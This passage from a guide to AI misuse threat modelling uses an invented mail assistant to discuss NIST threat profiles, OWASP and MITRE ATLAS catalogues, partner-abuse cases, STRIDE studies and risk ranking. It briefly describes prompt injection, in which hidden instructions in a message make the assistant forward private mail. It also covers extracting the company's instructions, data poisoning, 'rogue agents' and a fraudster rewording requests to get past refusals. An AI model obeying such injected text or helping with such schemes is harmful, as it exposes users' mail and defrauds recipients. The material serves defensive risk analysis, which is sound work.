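2. the chain of tasks they must complete to cause harm;
3. how far the model's capabilities help with each task;
4. the harm that results.

Breaking the misuse into tasks keeps a team from overestimating or underestimating the risk. A team that sees the assistant write a persuasive fraudulent message may assume that the assistant has made fraud easy, although the fraudster must still find victims and receive their money. But if the team considers only those obstacles, it may dismiss the risk, even though writing to each victim individually may have been the slowest part of the fraud. NIST notes that serious harm often takes a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them.

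One capability may need several profiles. NIST's example is software that finds security flaws automatically, which a criminal group and a nation state would use differently. The mail assistant needs separate profiles for a lone fraudster and an organised group with hundreds of accounts, because a per-account limit would slow the lone fraudster far more than the group.

NIST also asks developers to record how they chose the profiles, why they think the coverage is adequate, and how they will add new profiles. Writing this down takes little effort and is easy to skip. Without the record, a later reader can't tell whether the team chose to leave out the partner or never thought of that case.

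Threat profiles don't fit accidents well. The tenant's case has no threat actor, and its chain is a landlord sending a message and a tenant trusting the summary. The misuse-case template handles this better because it allows for an inadvertent misuser.

### What the catalogues cover

Published catalogues are most useful after the team has made its own list, because a team that starts with a catalogue may just copy its entries. OWASP maintains a list of ten risks for applications built on language models and another for AI agents, and MITRE maintains a catalogue called ATLAS.

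OWASP (2026) based the latest edition of its list of security risks for language-model applications, published in August 2026, on expert judgement and thousands of real incidents. The table lists the ten risks in the order reported in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, each with an invented example from the mail assistant.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | A stranger's message makes the assistant forward private mail |
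| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | A reply includes another customer's details |
| 3. Excessive agency | The assistant can delete messages, although none of its functions need this |
| 4. Supply chain | The company installs a component that someone has tampered with |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | Someone plants misleading text in data the company uses to adapt the model |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | One account makes so many requests that the service slows down for everyone |
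| 7. Misinformation | A summary gives the wrong date for renewing a lease |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | A user gets the assistant to reveal the company's instructions to the model |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index used to search mail returns passages from someone else's mailbox |
| 10. Improper output handling | The mail program runs code that the assistant wrote, without checking it |

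The list's ten entries cover the hidden instructions and the tenant's wrong date, but not the fraudulent subscriber or the partner. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* explains that prompt injection can come from a legitimate user's input as well as an attacker's, if the input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Tricking the assistant into dropping its safeguards would therefore count as prompt injection even when a subscriber does it, but getting it to write a polite reminder about a fictitious invoice would not, because the model has behaved as intended.

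A team that is still listing cases should ignore the order of the entries in OWASP's top ten. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the list based on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says teams work hard to prevent it, so few successful attacks reach public databases. This may be right, but the incident count would also be low if such attacks were rare. Misinformation ranks among the highest by incidents but only seventh on the final list, so a team that read only the top three entries would miss it.

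OWASP's list for agents, released in December 2025, matters because the assistant can send mail as well as write it. OWASP (2025) highlighted the hijacking of an agent's behaviour, the misuse of its tools and the abuse of its identity and privileges. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) describes another entry, "rogue agents", as compromised agents that act against their original purpose. These entries could help the team consider what could happen after a hidden instruction succeeds. They mostly cover agents that an attacker has subverted, but the fraudulent subscriber can misuse the assistant while it works as intended.

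A list of threats can cover less than its heading suggests. OWASP's *Input threats* describes only attacks on the AI system, such as evading its decisions, extracting its data, copying the model or exhausting its resources, although it also calls them "threats through use", which sounds like misuse by users.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is much larger. Its July 2026 edition groups attackers' techniques under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data. It comes closer than OWASP's lists to covering the subscriber. One technique, "External Harms", covers people who abuse their access to a system to cause harm outside it, including financial harm and harm to individuals. Another covers direct prompts by a user who wants to misuse the model itself, for example to generate harmful content. A third is using a language model for spearphishing, which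 means sending deceptive messages tailored to particular people.

These entries still don't describe the subscriber's whole scheme. MITRE defines phishing as a way to gain access to victims' systems, but the subscriber may want a payment and never touch the victim's computer. "External Harms" lists kinds of loss but not how an ordinary user would cause them. ATLAS doesn't cover the tenant's case at all, because it catalogues what adversaries do.

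ATLAS also rates each technique "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", depending on how far it has moved from theory to practice. These ratings can lag behind events, so a team that considers only "realized" techniques may miss misuse that has already occurred. For example, ATLAS rates phishing with deepfakes (convincing fake audio or video) as "feasible", although the same entry refers to several reported frauds, including one that allegedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

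### Abuse by intimate partners

The catalogues are least useful for identifying misuse by an abusive partner, so the team needs methods from people who study domestic abuse. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) cites a World Health Organization estimate that roughly a quarter of women who have had a partner experience violence from one. A service with 2 million users will almost certainly have both abusers and victims as users.

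Slupska and Tanczer (2021), in *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence*, use threat modelling to move attention from risks to systems towards risks to people. They analyse a smart lock and show how design decisions that seem neutral can make it easier for one member of a household to control another. Slupska (2021), in *Security Through Care*, turns the method into a version of Shostack's four questions:

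1. What are you building? Map the features that an abuser could co-opt, such as location tracking.
2. What can go wrong? Connect those features to the common ways in which abusers gain access and cause harm.
3. What can we do about it? Look for design changes that reduce the abuse.
4. Did you do a decent job? Monitor the product for abuse, to check whether the threat model was right.

The mail assistant has no location tracking, but it can search for travel bookings, which reveal much the same information. An abuser could also misuse its request history, its file of notes and its ability to send mail in the user's name. The team then considers how a partner would get access to each feature. The partner might know the password, pick up an unlocked phone or demand to see the screen. They could then learn from the history that the user had asked for help finding a refuge, or cancel the user's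 meeting with a friend by sending a message in the user's style.

*Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* updates an earlier model by Slupska and Tanczer that adds low-skill methods like these to the attacks analysts usually consider. One category, exposure of information, includes both posting private material and threatening to post it. A threat may be enough to control someone even if no data has moved, so nothing unusual would appear in the company's logs.

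Account recovery deserves a separate check, because it often depends on facts that a partner knows. In Dark Reading's *When Your Biggest Security and Privacy Threats Come From the Ones You*, Schneier recalls that Facebook once let people recover an account by picking out their friends in photographs. Facebook assumed that only the owner would recognise them, but a partner would too.

In some cases, the person typing is the victim. *Same violence, different answer* describes a hypothetical woman whose partner insists on knowing her location at all times. She has stopped arguing and asks an AI assistant to draft the letter he expects, in which she apologises for refusing, accepts the blame and promises to keep her location on. Her request is genuine, and the letter may even keep her safe that evening, but it also helps her partner control her. A team that assumes every user acts freely will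 not think of this case. It is also hard to decide what the assistant should do, because it can't know her circumstances and refusing might put her in danger.

Victims may also ask the assistant for advice. The same paper cites an expert review of four models, two of them built for people facing partner violence. The reviewers judged most answers about abuse through technology inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe, and 60% of responses left out critical safety warnings. The team should therefore list bad advice to a victim as a separate case, closer to the tenant's case than to the partner's.

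Finally, a team should write separate cases for misuse against strangers and against partners, even when the requests are nearly the same. A model might refuse to help someone monitor a stranger but agree when the target is a girlfriend. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) tests whether describing a relationship as intimate changes how readily chatbots comply with harmful requests. The mail assistant's team could run the same comparison in its own tests.

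### Who takes part, and which company does what

No single specialist will think of all these cases. The engineers who wrote the prompt-assembly code know what goes into the prompt, and the security reviewers know the existing controls. Support staff read the complaints, so they are often the first to learn how people misuse a product. A fraud investigator can say which part of a scheme usually takes the most work. For partner abuse, the team needs someone who works with survivors, and it should pay for that person's time. NIST warns that developers may not have the expertise to assess some risks, and suggests using expert opinion, case studies and real data to find gaps in the threat profiles.

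The meeting also needs somebody with the authority to drop a function. Otherwise, the team may spend its time thinking of defences for a function that isn't worth having. The underlying question is which uses a design should restrict. REPHRAIN's *Trust and Abusability Toolkit* treats this as a matter of abusability, which it defines as the possibility that malicious actors might turn a system to harmful activity. It contrasts this with usability, which concerns the uses a design should enable. Developers should raise the question of abusability during threat modelling and again in testing.

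If the company buys its model from another firm, the two have to divide the work. NIST addresses its guidelines mainly to the firm that first develops a model, because that firm knows most about the model's design and basic capabilities. Companies that build products on the model can start from the information the developer shares. NIST suggests they review all seven of its objectives if necessary, but focus particularly on putting safeguards in place before release and monitoring misuse afterwards.

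That emphasis could mislead a product team into treating identifying misuse as the developer's job. The developer can test whether the model will write a fraudulent letter, but it may not know that this product can read an inbox, keeps notes about its users or lets new accounts write to strangers. Only the mail company knows these things, and it also sets sending limits, handles complaints and can close accounts. It should ask the developer for test results, known weaknesses and reports of misuse elsewhere, then make its own list.

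Other organisations have smaller roles. NIST notes that platforms that don't run a model may still carry its output. In the subscriber's fraud, the victims' mail services carry the messages and may spot them before the assistant's own company does. NIST also expects users and the public to report misuse, so someone who receives a fraudulent message needs a way to report it without an account.

### A complete misuse case: fraud by a subscriber

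Sindre and Opdahl's template is easy to combine with NIST's threat profile because it already has fields for the actor (the misuser profile), the chain of tasks (the basic path) and the harm (the worst-case threat and the stakeholders). It lacks only a field for how much the model helps with each task, so the combined form needs one extra column. The first table gives the general facts of the case.

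| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Subscriber defrauds people with tailored e-mails |
| Requirement it breaks | Nobody uses the assistant to obtain money by deception |
| Misuser profile (threat actor) | A paying subscriber who works alone for money, has no special technical skill and writes the victims' language poorly |
| Preconditions | A new account can use every function at once; the assistant will draft mail to people the subscriber has never written to |
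| Assumptions | The subscriber can find details about the victims; some victims trust a message that is well written and personal; the subscriber has a way to receive money |
| Related business rule | All paying customers get the same limits from the first day |
| Alternative paths | The subscriber copies the drafts into another mail service; the assistant refuses, so the subscriber presents the request as ordinary business |
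| Worst-case threat | The fraud continues for months across many accounts, and other mail services begin to block the company's mail |
| Stakeholders and threats | Recipients lose money; the people or firms the subscriber impersonates lose their reputation; honest customers' mail doesn't arrive; the company loses customers |
| Catalogue entries | In ATLAS, spearphishing with a language model and "External Harms" (financial); none in OWASP's list for language-model applications |

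The second table shows the basic path. Its middle column comes from NIST's profile, and the capture points are places where somebody could stop or detect the fraud.

| Task | How much the assistant helps | Possible capture points |
|---|---|---|
| Open an account | Not at all | Checks on payment details and links to closed accounts |
| Choose victims and collect details about them | Little, unless the details are already in the subscriber's mailbox | None in the product if the subscriber does this elsewhere |
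| Write to each victim | A great deal, by producing fluent, personal messages quickly | Refusal by the model; comparison of drafts across the whole account |
| Send the messages | Somewhat, because it can send them itself | Limits on mail to new recipients; filters at the victims' mail services |
| Answer replies and keep up the deception | A great deal, by reading each reply and drafting the next message | Repeated patterns across conversations; reports from recipients |
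| Receive the money | Not at all | Checks by banks, outside the company's control |

Writing the case out this way makes it clear that the assistant helps mainly with two tasks, writing the messages and answering the replies. A company that thinks of fraud as sending one deceptive message might overlook the second task, and test whether the assistant will write such a message but not whether it will continue the deception over 20 replies.

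The capture points at these two tasks are less reliable than they seem. A reminder about an unpaid invoice reads the same whether or not the invoice exists, so the model often has no reason to refuse. The fraud may be visible only across many messages, for example when one account sends the same demand to 300 people it has never written to before. To detect that, the company has to examine patterns in its customers' mail, which reduces their privacy. The team should record that loss of privacy beside the capture point.

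The subscriber could also copy each draft into another mail service. Limits on sending would then have no effect, and the company might never see the replies or hear from the victims. Comparing drafts across the account would still work, because the subscriber has to use the assistant to write them.

The business rule is the easiest thing to reconsider. Giving every customer full use of the assistant on the first day is convenient, but it also lets a fraudster replace a closed account within minutes. The team shouldn't decide yet whether to change the rule, because that depends on how much the assistant adds to what a fraudster could already do with other tools, and on how this case compares with the others on the list.

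## How complete the list is, and what language models add

A team cannot count the misuse cases it has missed, because it has no complete list to check against. Researchers work around this by having experts write a reference list for one system and checking how much of it other people find. Most of these experiments cover security threats to conventional software, so they provide only indirect evidence about cases like the subscriber's fraud or the tenant's wrong date. But they give some idea of how much trained people miss even when they follow a method step by step.

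### Experiments with STRIDE

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, asked 57 master's students to apply STRIDE to a system for publishing digital newspapers. The detailed results come from the first two years, when 41 students worked in ten teams. After three lectures and a four-hour lab, the teams had about ten days to finish. Each team drew a data-flow diagram, went through a published catalogue of threats for each kind of element, and wrote up the threats it found in Sindre and Opdahl's misuse-case template. Two security experts then marked the lists independently and discussed the few threats they disagreed about.

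The average list had 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and left out 39 that the experts thought applied. On average, about 81% of the threats a team listed were correct (precision), but the team found only about 36% of the threats that existed (recall). The teams varied widely. One found 8 of 60 threats, while another found 53 of 55 but also listed 15 incorrect ones. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more threats.

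Even 36% may be too high. The experts counted a threat as missed only if it was in the catalogue the students were already using, so missing a harm outside the catalogue could not lower anyone's score. A team analysing the mail assistant could get full marks on such a test and still have no entry for the subscriber or the partner.

The work was also slow. The students found 1.8 correct threats per person-hour of searching, or 0.9 counting the time to write them up. At the second rate, a list of 20 misuse cases would take about 22 person-hours. A product team can spend that long on an important feature, but probably not on every small change.

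*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated a different experiment, in which some students examined the diagram one element at a time and others one interaction at a time, such as a sensor sending data to a server. The original experiment had 110 students, in teams of about four. The replication had 45, nearly all in pairs, who spent about two hours on a home-monitoring system.

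| Study and variant | Correct threats per team | Precision | Correct threats per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, by element | 14.3 | 62% | 4.35 |
| Original, by interaction | 11.6 | 58% | 3.27 |
| Replication, by element | 5.3 | 40% | 2.5 |
| Replication, by interaction | 5.9 | 43% | 3.57 |

Neither study found a significant difference in precision or speed between the variants. The replication measured hours per team, so its rates are not comparable with the 1.8 threats per person-hour above. Its precision was low partly because the researchers marked strictly, counting an entry as wrong if it named a type of threat without describing how it could happen. One team had 63 wrong entries. The replication did not measure recall, so it does not show how many threats the students missed.

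Students also tend to miss the same kinds of threat. In both experiments they found fewer cases of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of the other four STRIDE types. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) notes that in earlier studies non-experts concentrated on tampering, denial of service and information disclosure, while experts covered the categories more evenly. This matters for the mail assistant because hidden instructions in a message are an elevation of privilege.

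It is unclear how far results from students apply to professionals. In *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security*, graduate students who were new to security modelling performed much like security experts. A bow-tie diagram shows the causes of an unwanted event on one side and its consequences on the other. But the task had a well-defined scope and involved a familiar system. Experience may matter more when analysing an assistant that can write almost anything for 2 million people, because the system is unfamiliar and its scope is not well defined.

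### Long lists in industry

A long list can contain fewer useful cases than a short one. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams of vehicle-industry professionals who analysed the same system, an app for updating vehicle software. One team of three people used ordinary STRIDE. The other team, of four, used eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts first decide which assets matter most and then look mainly for threats to those. Each team had up to six hours.

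The STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13. The researchers, who checked their marking with experts from the company, judged 12 of the STRIDE team's threats and all 13 of the eSTRIDE team's correct. The STRIDE team's other 15 threats were not detailed enough to judge. For one of them, the STRIDE team wrote, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The eSTRIDE team described the same threat by naming the data an attacker could collect and what the attacker could reach with it. The eSTRIDE team also found eight high-priority threats, including all four that the STRIDE team found.

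Measured precision depends heavily on how vague entries are counted. In 2019, the researchers left the 15 unclear threats out of the calculation, so both teams had a precision of 100%. A longer version of *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, counted the same entries as wrong, and the STRIDE team's precision fell to about 44%. A product team that reports only the number of cases on its list has the same problem, because an entry such as "Someone uses the assistant for fraud" adds one to the total but gives testers nothing to test.

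The longer version adds a second company, where the participants knew their system well but had little security background. Its two small teams found 40 and 32 correct threats, with only 14 on both lists. The teams mostly found different threats, even though they had the same documents and similar experience.

These studies show what can happen, but they are too small to settle which method is better. Each method had one team per company, so one perceptive or talkative person could account for the difference. In the 2019 study, Tuma and colleagues thought team dynamics might explain some of the differences in how the teams worked.

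### Misuse cases compared with attack trees

People seem to find more threats with attack trees, which start from an attacker's goal, than with misuse cases. Students did so in two experiments, and *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* reports the same tendency among practitioners in their own workplaces. But Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, note that the difference among practitioners was not statistically significant, so it may have been due to chance.

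Finding more threats is also not necessarily better. An attack tree encourages people to list many routes to one goal, such as the four ways to open a safe, so ten more threats might all lead to the same harm. The practitioners who used misuse cases tended to find threats that belong to earlier stages of development. Finding these could be more useful than producing a longer list, because a team that finds a problem early can still drop the function or change who may use it.

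*Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases (2005)*, a master's thesis archived at the Norwegian university NTNU, followed one software team as it adopted the method. Workshops and interviews showed that misuse cases were easy to learn and use, and gave good results for the time spent. This is some evidence that busy developers will accept the method, but we can't tell from it how many misuse cases the team missed.

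None of these methods includes a test for when the analysis is complete. Mbaka and Tuma (2024) write that threat analysis has no "definition-of-done", and that practitioners spend time rechecking the material to reassure themselves that they have missed nothing important. Language models can produce candidate misuse cases faster, which would help with this.

### Incident reports and generated harms

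The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news reports about harm caused by AI failures. A team can take a report about a similar product, work out what people did with the product and who was harmed, and check whether its own feature would allow the same thing. Colleagues also find real incidents hard to dismiss as far-fetched. But the database contains only what journalists and contributors noticed, so it is likely to miss cases such as a partner quietly reading someone's mail or a tenant misreading a date.

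Searching the database by hand takes time. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *FARSIGHT*, describe a tool that does it while a developer is writing a prompt (the text that tells a model what to do). Farsight works in four steps:

1. It turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and compares this with embeddings of more than 3,000 incident reports.
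2. A symbol on the screen shows how many reports are similar, and the developer can click on it to read the headlines.
3. A language model suggests ways people might use the application, sorts them into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuse, and adds a possible harm to each.
4. The developer can open a tree that runs from the application to its uses, from each use to the people it affects, and from each person to possible harms. The developer can edit or delete any entry, add new ones and rate how severe a harm is.

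For the mail assistant, one branch might start with people who use summaries to keep up with official letters, continue to a tenant with a deadline, and end with the tenant losing their home because the summary was wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 Google employees who had experience writing prompts. Each first spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, the harms that an e-mail summariser might cause. Next, they examined a tool that detects abusive text. A third of them used Farsight, a third used a simpler version without the tree, and a third used a written guide that combined Microsoft's advice on harm modelling with a published list of harm types. Finally, they listed the harms that an article summariser might cause, again without help.

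On average, people who had used Farsight named 2.4 more harms in the last task than in the first, and those who had used the simpler version named 3 more. The group with the written guide did not improve. In a separate comparison, 28 participants also tried a second aid, and they produced about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide. That count included harms written by the model that the participant agreed with and would have reported to colleagues.

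Participants also changed how they looked for harms. At first, most thought about how the software could fail. After using Farsight, more began with who would use it and for what, and more considered deliberate misuse and people who never use the product. Some built on the tool's suggestions. One participant saw that moderators might use the abuse detector to remove posts and that hate groups might use it to find recruits. The participant concluded that moderators could face death threats from people whose posts they had removed.

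The evidence on quality is much weaker. Seven people rated the 989 harms for likelihood and severity, with three ratings for each harm, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the aids. But the raters barely agreed, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Ratings this inconsistent could easily have hidden a real difference in quality. Four of the seven raters were authors of the paper, though they did not know which aid had produced which harm.

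The study also had no reference list to compare against, so three extra harms could be a large or small share of what was missing. Farsight used PaLM 2, an old Google model that is much weaker than current ones. A current model would probably write better suggestions, but the incident reports would have the same gaps. Participants rated the incident panel lower than the tool's other features, in some cases because the reports had little to do with their prompts.

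For *Atlas of AI Risks*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2024) asked 40 members of the public to write to regulators about facial recognition, and found 22 different uses and 18 risks in the messages. A language model then generated 138 uses, about six times as many. The researchers judged that 91 of these already existed, 39 were on the way and 8 were unlikely. Reviewers accepted 93% of the risks that the model attached to the uses.

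The comparison is biased towards the model, because the 40 people were arguing for or against particular uses and nobody had asked them for a complete list. Agreement among the reviewers was also low. Still, the model covered areas that people had neglected. European law would ban or treat as high-risk nearly all the uses in the messages, such as tracking citizens in public places, whereas almost half of the model's were low-risk. People also said little about technical failures or users trusting the system too much, both of which are common in reported incidents.

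A team that uses a language model to write misuse cases shifts much of its own work from writing cases to checking them, and it can make mistakes there too. In 2024, Mbaka and Tuma designed an experiment to test whether a model's advice helps people tell real threats from bogus ones. They expected participants who trusted the first answer to accept more of the bogus threats.

### Checking a claimed risk against evidence

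In *LITMUS*, an IBM Research paper, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) try to make the checking more reliable by looking for evidence. The user describes an application and picks a risk from a standard list of 24, such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". LITMUS combines the two into a claim that the risk applies to the application, and a language model splits that claim into smaller ones about parts of the application. For the mail assistant, these might be about drafting messages and answering replies.

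LITMUS then searches the web for each smaller claim and estimates from the results how likely the evidence is to support it. If the evidence supports more than half of the smaller claims, LITMUS marks the risk as relevant. The user gets links to the sources, including any that contradict the claim.

The researchers tested this with risks that applied to a system and risks that did not. For the first kind, they took 200 examples from the AI Incident Database and had a model rewrite each as a description of the system before the incident. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which posted racist messages and was offline within 24 hours, was described as a chatbot that "aims to learn from interactions". For the second kind, they used ChatGPT to generate 120 pairs of applications and unrelated risks, such as unfair discrimination by a system that changes lanes when its sensors show enough room.

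The researchers tested LITMUS and a plain language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, on all 320 examples. They worded each claim two ways, once stating that the risk applied and once that it did not. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall into one number, with 1 as the best possible score.

| Wording and system | Real risks recognised (of 200) | Irrelevant risks called relevant (of 120) | F1 |
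|---|---|---|---|
| "Is a risk", plain model | 199 | 32 | 0.92 |
| "Is a risk", LITMUS | 196 | 33 | 0.91 |
| "Is not a risk", plain model | 200 | 55 | 0.87 |
| "Is not a risk", LITMUS | 177 | 11 | 0.91 |

Tirupathi and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the plain model is biased towards finding a risk in any application. With the positive wording, the plain model did as well as LITMUS, and both accepted about a quarter of the irrelevant risks. The plain model did worse only with the negative wording, and it still rejected more than half of the irrelevant risks. LITMUS raised far fewer false alarms with that wording but missed 23 real risks, up from 4 with the positive wording. For a team building a list, a missed risk is usually worse than a false alarm, which somebody can delete in a minute.

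LITMUS has a clearer advantage in its sources. When the researchers checked 75 references from the plain model, only a third had the title of a real paper, and fewer than a fifth were correct in every detail. LITMUS links to real pages that a reader can check, though these may still be poor evidence. In one of the paper's examples, LITMUS gives a probability of 0.98 that "exposure to toxic content" is a risk for software that analyses data about vehicle fleets. The evidence it offers is a general remark that training data from public websites often contains toxic material.

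LITMUS is weakest on harms that nobody has written about. When a search finds no evidence for or against a risk, LITMUS returns the same verdict as when it finds evidence against it. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge this and advise readers to treat such results as gaps in the evidence. The test could not measure how much this weakness matters, because every real risk in it came from a database of published incidents.

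Published evidence can also be misleading. One description in the test, based on the property company Zillow, was of a system for predicting house prices. Zillow had closed a division after its price predictions proved inaccurate, but LITMUS found research on accurate price prediction and ruled out poor performance as a risk.

A team could use LITMUS to find support for a case that colleagues doubt, but should not use it to delete cases. Its 24 risks are also broad categories. LITMUS would probably find plenty of evidence that fraud and loss of privacy are relevant to a mail assistant, but somebody would still have to think of the partner who reads the history of requests.

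### Estimating what is missing

Two teams that work separately can estimate how many misuse cases they have both missed. Suppose the mail company has two teams list misuse cases for the assistant without seeing each other's work. The first team finds 18 cases and the second finds 15, with 9 on both lists. Together they have found 18 + 15 − 9 = 24 different cases.

The first team found 9 of the second team's 15 cases, or 60%. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all cases, the first team has found about 60% of all cases. Its 18 cases then imply a total of 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30. The two teams found 24 different cases between them, so about 6 are missing. The formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap: 18 × 15 ÷ 9 = 30. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting how many in the next catch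 have a mark.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap, which is partly a matter of judgement. One team may write "partner reads the user's mail" and the other "partner reads the history of requests", and somebody has to decide whether these are the same case. If the overlap were 7, the formula would give a total of about 39 cases, with 13 missing. If it were 11, the total would be about 25, with only 2 or 3 missing. The teams should remove mistaken entries first, because a wrong case that appears on only one list inflates the estimate.

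The more serious problem is that the formula assumes the teams' findings are independent, meaning that each team is as likely to find a case the other found as one the other missed. In practice, almost everyone thinks of some cases and hardly anyone thinks of others. The table below shows how 42 cases could produce the same lists.

| Kind of case | Exist | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find | Neither finds |
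|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 10 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Obscure | 32 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 42 | 18 | 15 | 9 | 18 |

The company would see 18, 15 and 9 as before and conclude that 6 cases were missing, when the real number was 18. The obvious cases make up most of the overlap, so the two lists look more complete than they are. Any cases that neither team could ever think of, perhaps because nobody on either team had worked with survivors of abuse, would not affect the estimate, however many there were.

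The industrial studies show that the formula can also overestimate the number of threats. In the vehicle-update case, the two teams found 12 and 13 correct threats, with 6 in common, which gives an estimate of 26 threats in total, 7 of them missing. At the second company, the teams found 40 and 32, with 14 in common, which gives about 91 in total, 33 of them missing. But one team in each pair was deliberately skipping less important threats, which reduced the overlap and probably made these estimates too high. For the high-priority threats in the vehicle-update case, the formula gives a total of eight, all of which the teams had found. That result is based on four shared threats and the work of seven people, which is too little evidence to rely on.

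A language model could serve as another team, but its list would not be independent of the others. Models learn from the same catalogues, news reports and security advice that engineers read, so they are likely to suggest many of the same cases. Running one model twice would be worse, because the second list would share most of the first one's gaps. It makes more sense to have people write their lists first and then add any new cases the model suggests, so that its suggestions can't influence the human lists and the company can still compare them.

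The best way to reduce shared blind spots is to choose teams that know different things. A fraud investigator and someone who supports abuse survivors may produce a list that barely overlaps with the engineers', and the formula would then give a very high total. That total would mean little as an estimate, but it would be a good reason to keep looking. A large overlap between two teams of engineers is a much weaker reason to stop. The mail company should therefore carry its 24 cases forward with a note that about 6 more are probably missing, and possibly many more.

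## Ranking misuse cases

The mail company cannot work on all 24 of its misuse cases at once, so it has to rank them. The usual method is to estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, then multiply the two. NIST asks developers to estimate both for every threat profile. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, defines risk as the expected size of the harm, which is the product of these two estimates.

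### Likelihood times impact

Suppose the assistant handles 20 million requests a day and gets the summary wrong in 1 of every 10,000, or 2,000 a day. Hidden instructions in a stranger's message succeed only about once a day, but each success does far more damage.

| | Wrong summaries | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| Times a day | 2,000 | 1 |
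| Average loss each time | $20 | $30,000 |
| Loss per day | $40,000 | $30,000 |

By this rule, the team should deal with wrong summaries first. Microsoft objects that the rule doesn't work for products used at massive scale. A behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day worldwide, yet a team that multiplies a severe harm by such a small likelihood may feel safe ignoring it.

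The arithmetic works at scale if the team counts harms per day rather than per request. Even a harm that occurs in one request in 20 million costs about $11 million a year if it costs $30,000 a day. Microsoft's warning applies better to teams that use scores. A team that rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 might give hidden instructions 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and wrong summaries 4 and 2. The products are 5 and 8, which make hidden instructions look much less important than the dollar figures do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than they are.

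The dollar figures are not very precise either. If hidden instructions succeeded twice a day instead of once, the loss would be $60,000 and the order would reverse. The average of $20 can also hide large differences between losses. If 1,999 of the wrong summaries cost $10 each, the last one could cost $20,010 without changing the average, and that might be the case of the tenant who loses the flat.

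### Putting impact first

Microsoft's alternative prioritizes cases by impact, however rare they are, and uses likelihood to choose the kind of response each one needs. The response to rare, severe failures may rely on people to review and escalate them, while frequent failures need automated controls.

This puts hidden instructions ahead of wrong summaries. Hidden instructions succeed about once a day, so the company could have a person investigate every success that somebody notices. Nobody could investigate 2,000 wrong summaries a day, so those need software, such as a program that checks whether each date in a summary also appears in the original message.

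Likelihood estimates are less reliable when the harm comes from an attacker. The rate of wrong summaries will probably stay about the same until the company changes the model. But the rate of successful attacks depends on what attackers do, and if somebody publishes a method that works, one success a day could become hundreds. The damage from each success is easier to estimate and less likely to change suddenly.

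On the other hand, a team can imagine a catastrophe for almost any feature. If likelihood never affects priority, far-fetched disasters will take up time that could have prevented real losses, and small harms will never reach the top of the list, even when they affect 2,000 people a day. Multiplying likelihood by impact also lets the company compare a daily loss with the cost of preventing it, which a ranking by impact alone does not.

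Some industries set a maximum likelihood for each level of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give an example from US aviation, where failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. If the mail company limited its worst harms to one in a billion requests, it would accept one about every 50 days. Hidden instructions would be 50 times over that limit. The company would still have to justify the number, and it has far less data about its failures than the aviation industry does.

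### Harms without a price and harms to outsiders

Neither rule tells the team how to measure impact. The partner who tracks a user through their mail may cause no financial loss, and no one can put a sensible price on living in fear or being attacked. If the team leaves the dollar column blank, a spreadsheet will treat the harm as zero. Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis handles such harms badly, and that risk-management standards do not require a team to express risk as a single value.

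A company may also count only its own losses. The fraudulent subscriber pays the monthly fee, and the victims are mostly other companies' customers, so the fraud might cost the mail company nothing until other services start blocking its mail. The $30,000 figure for hidden instructions could similarly leave out harm to the people who wrote to the user in confidence. Putting impact first does not correct this, because the team's impact figures would still omit those harms.

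The mail team would do better to describe each harm in words, and say who suffers it, before adding any numbers. It could then put every case in which someone might lose their safety, their home or a large part of their savings in a top group, and use daily losses only to order cases within a group. The hidden instructions case and the partner case would both go in the top group. Wrong dates in messages about housing, courts or medical treatment would go there too, and the team should separate them from other wrong summaries. The partner case has no daily loss to compare, so someone has to rank it within the group by judgement, preferably with the specialist who works with survivors.

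### Marginal risk

Some of the harm on the list would happen without the assistant. Marginal risk is the risk the assistant adds, compared with a baseline such as the tools people already have. NIST's draft guidelines apply only to this added risk. They tell developers to consider how many people might want to misuse a model, and whether the model increases the scale or frequency of misuse or makes it cheaper or more effective. They also tell developers to allow for barriers the model does not remove, such as the need for physical materials.

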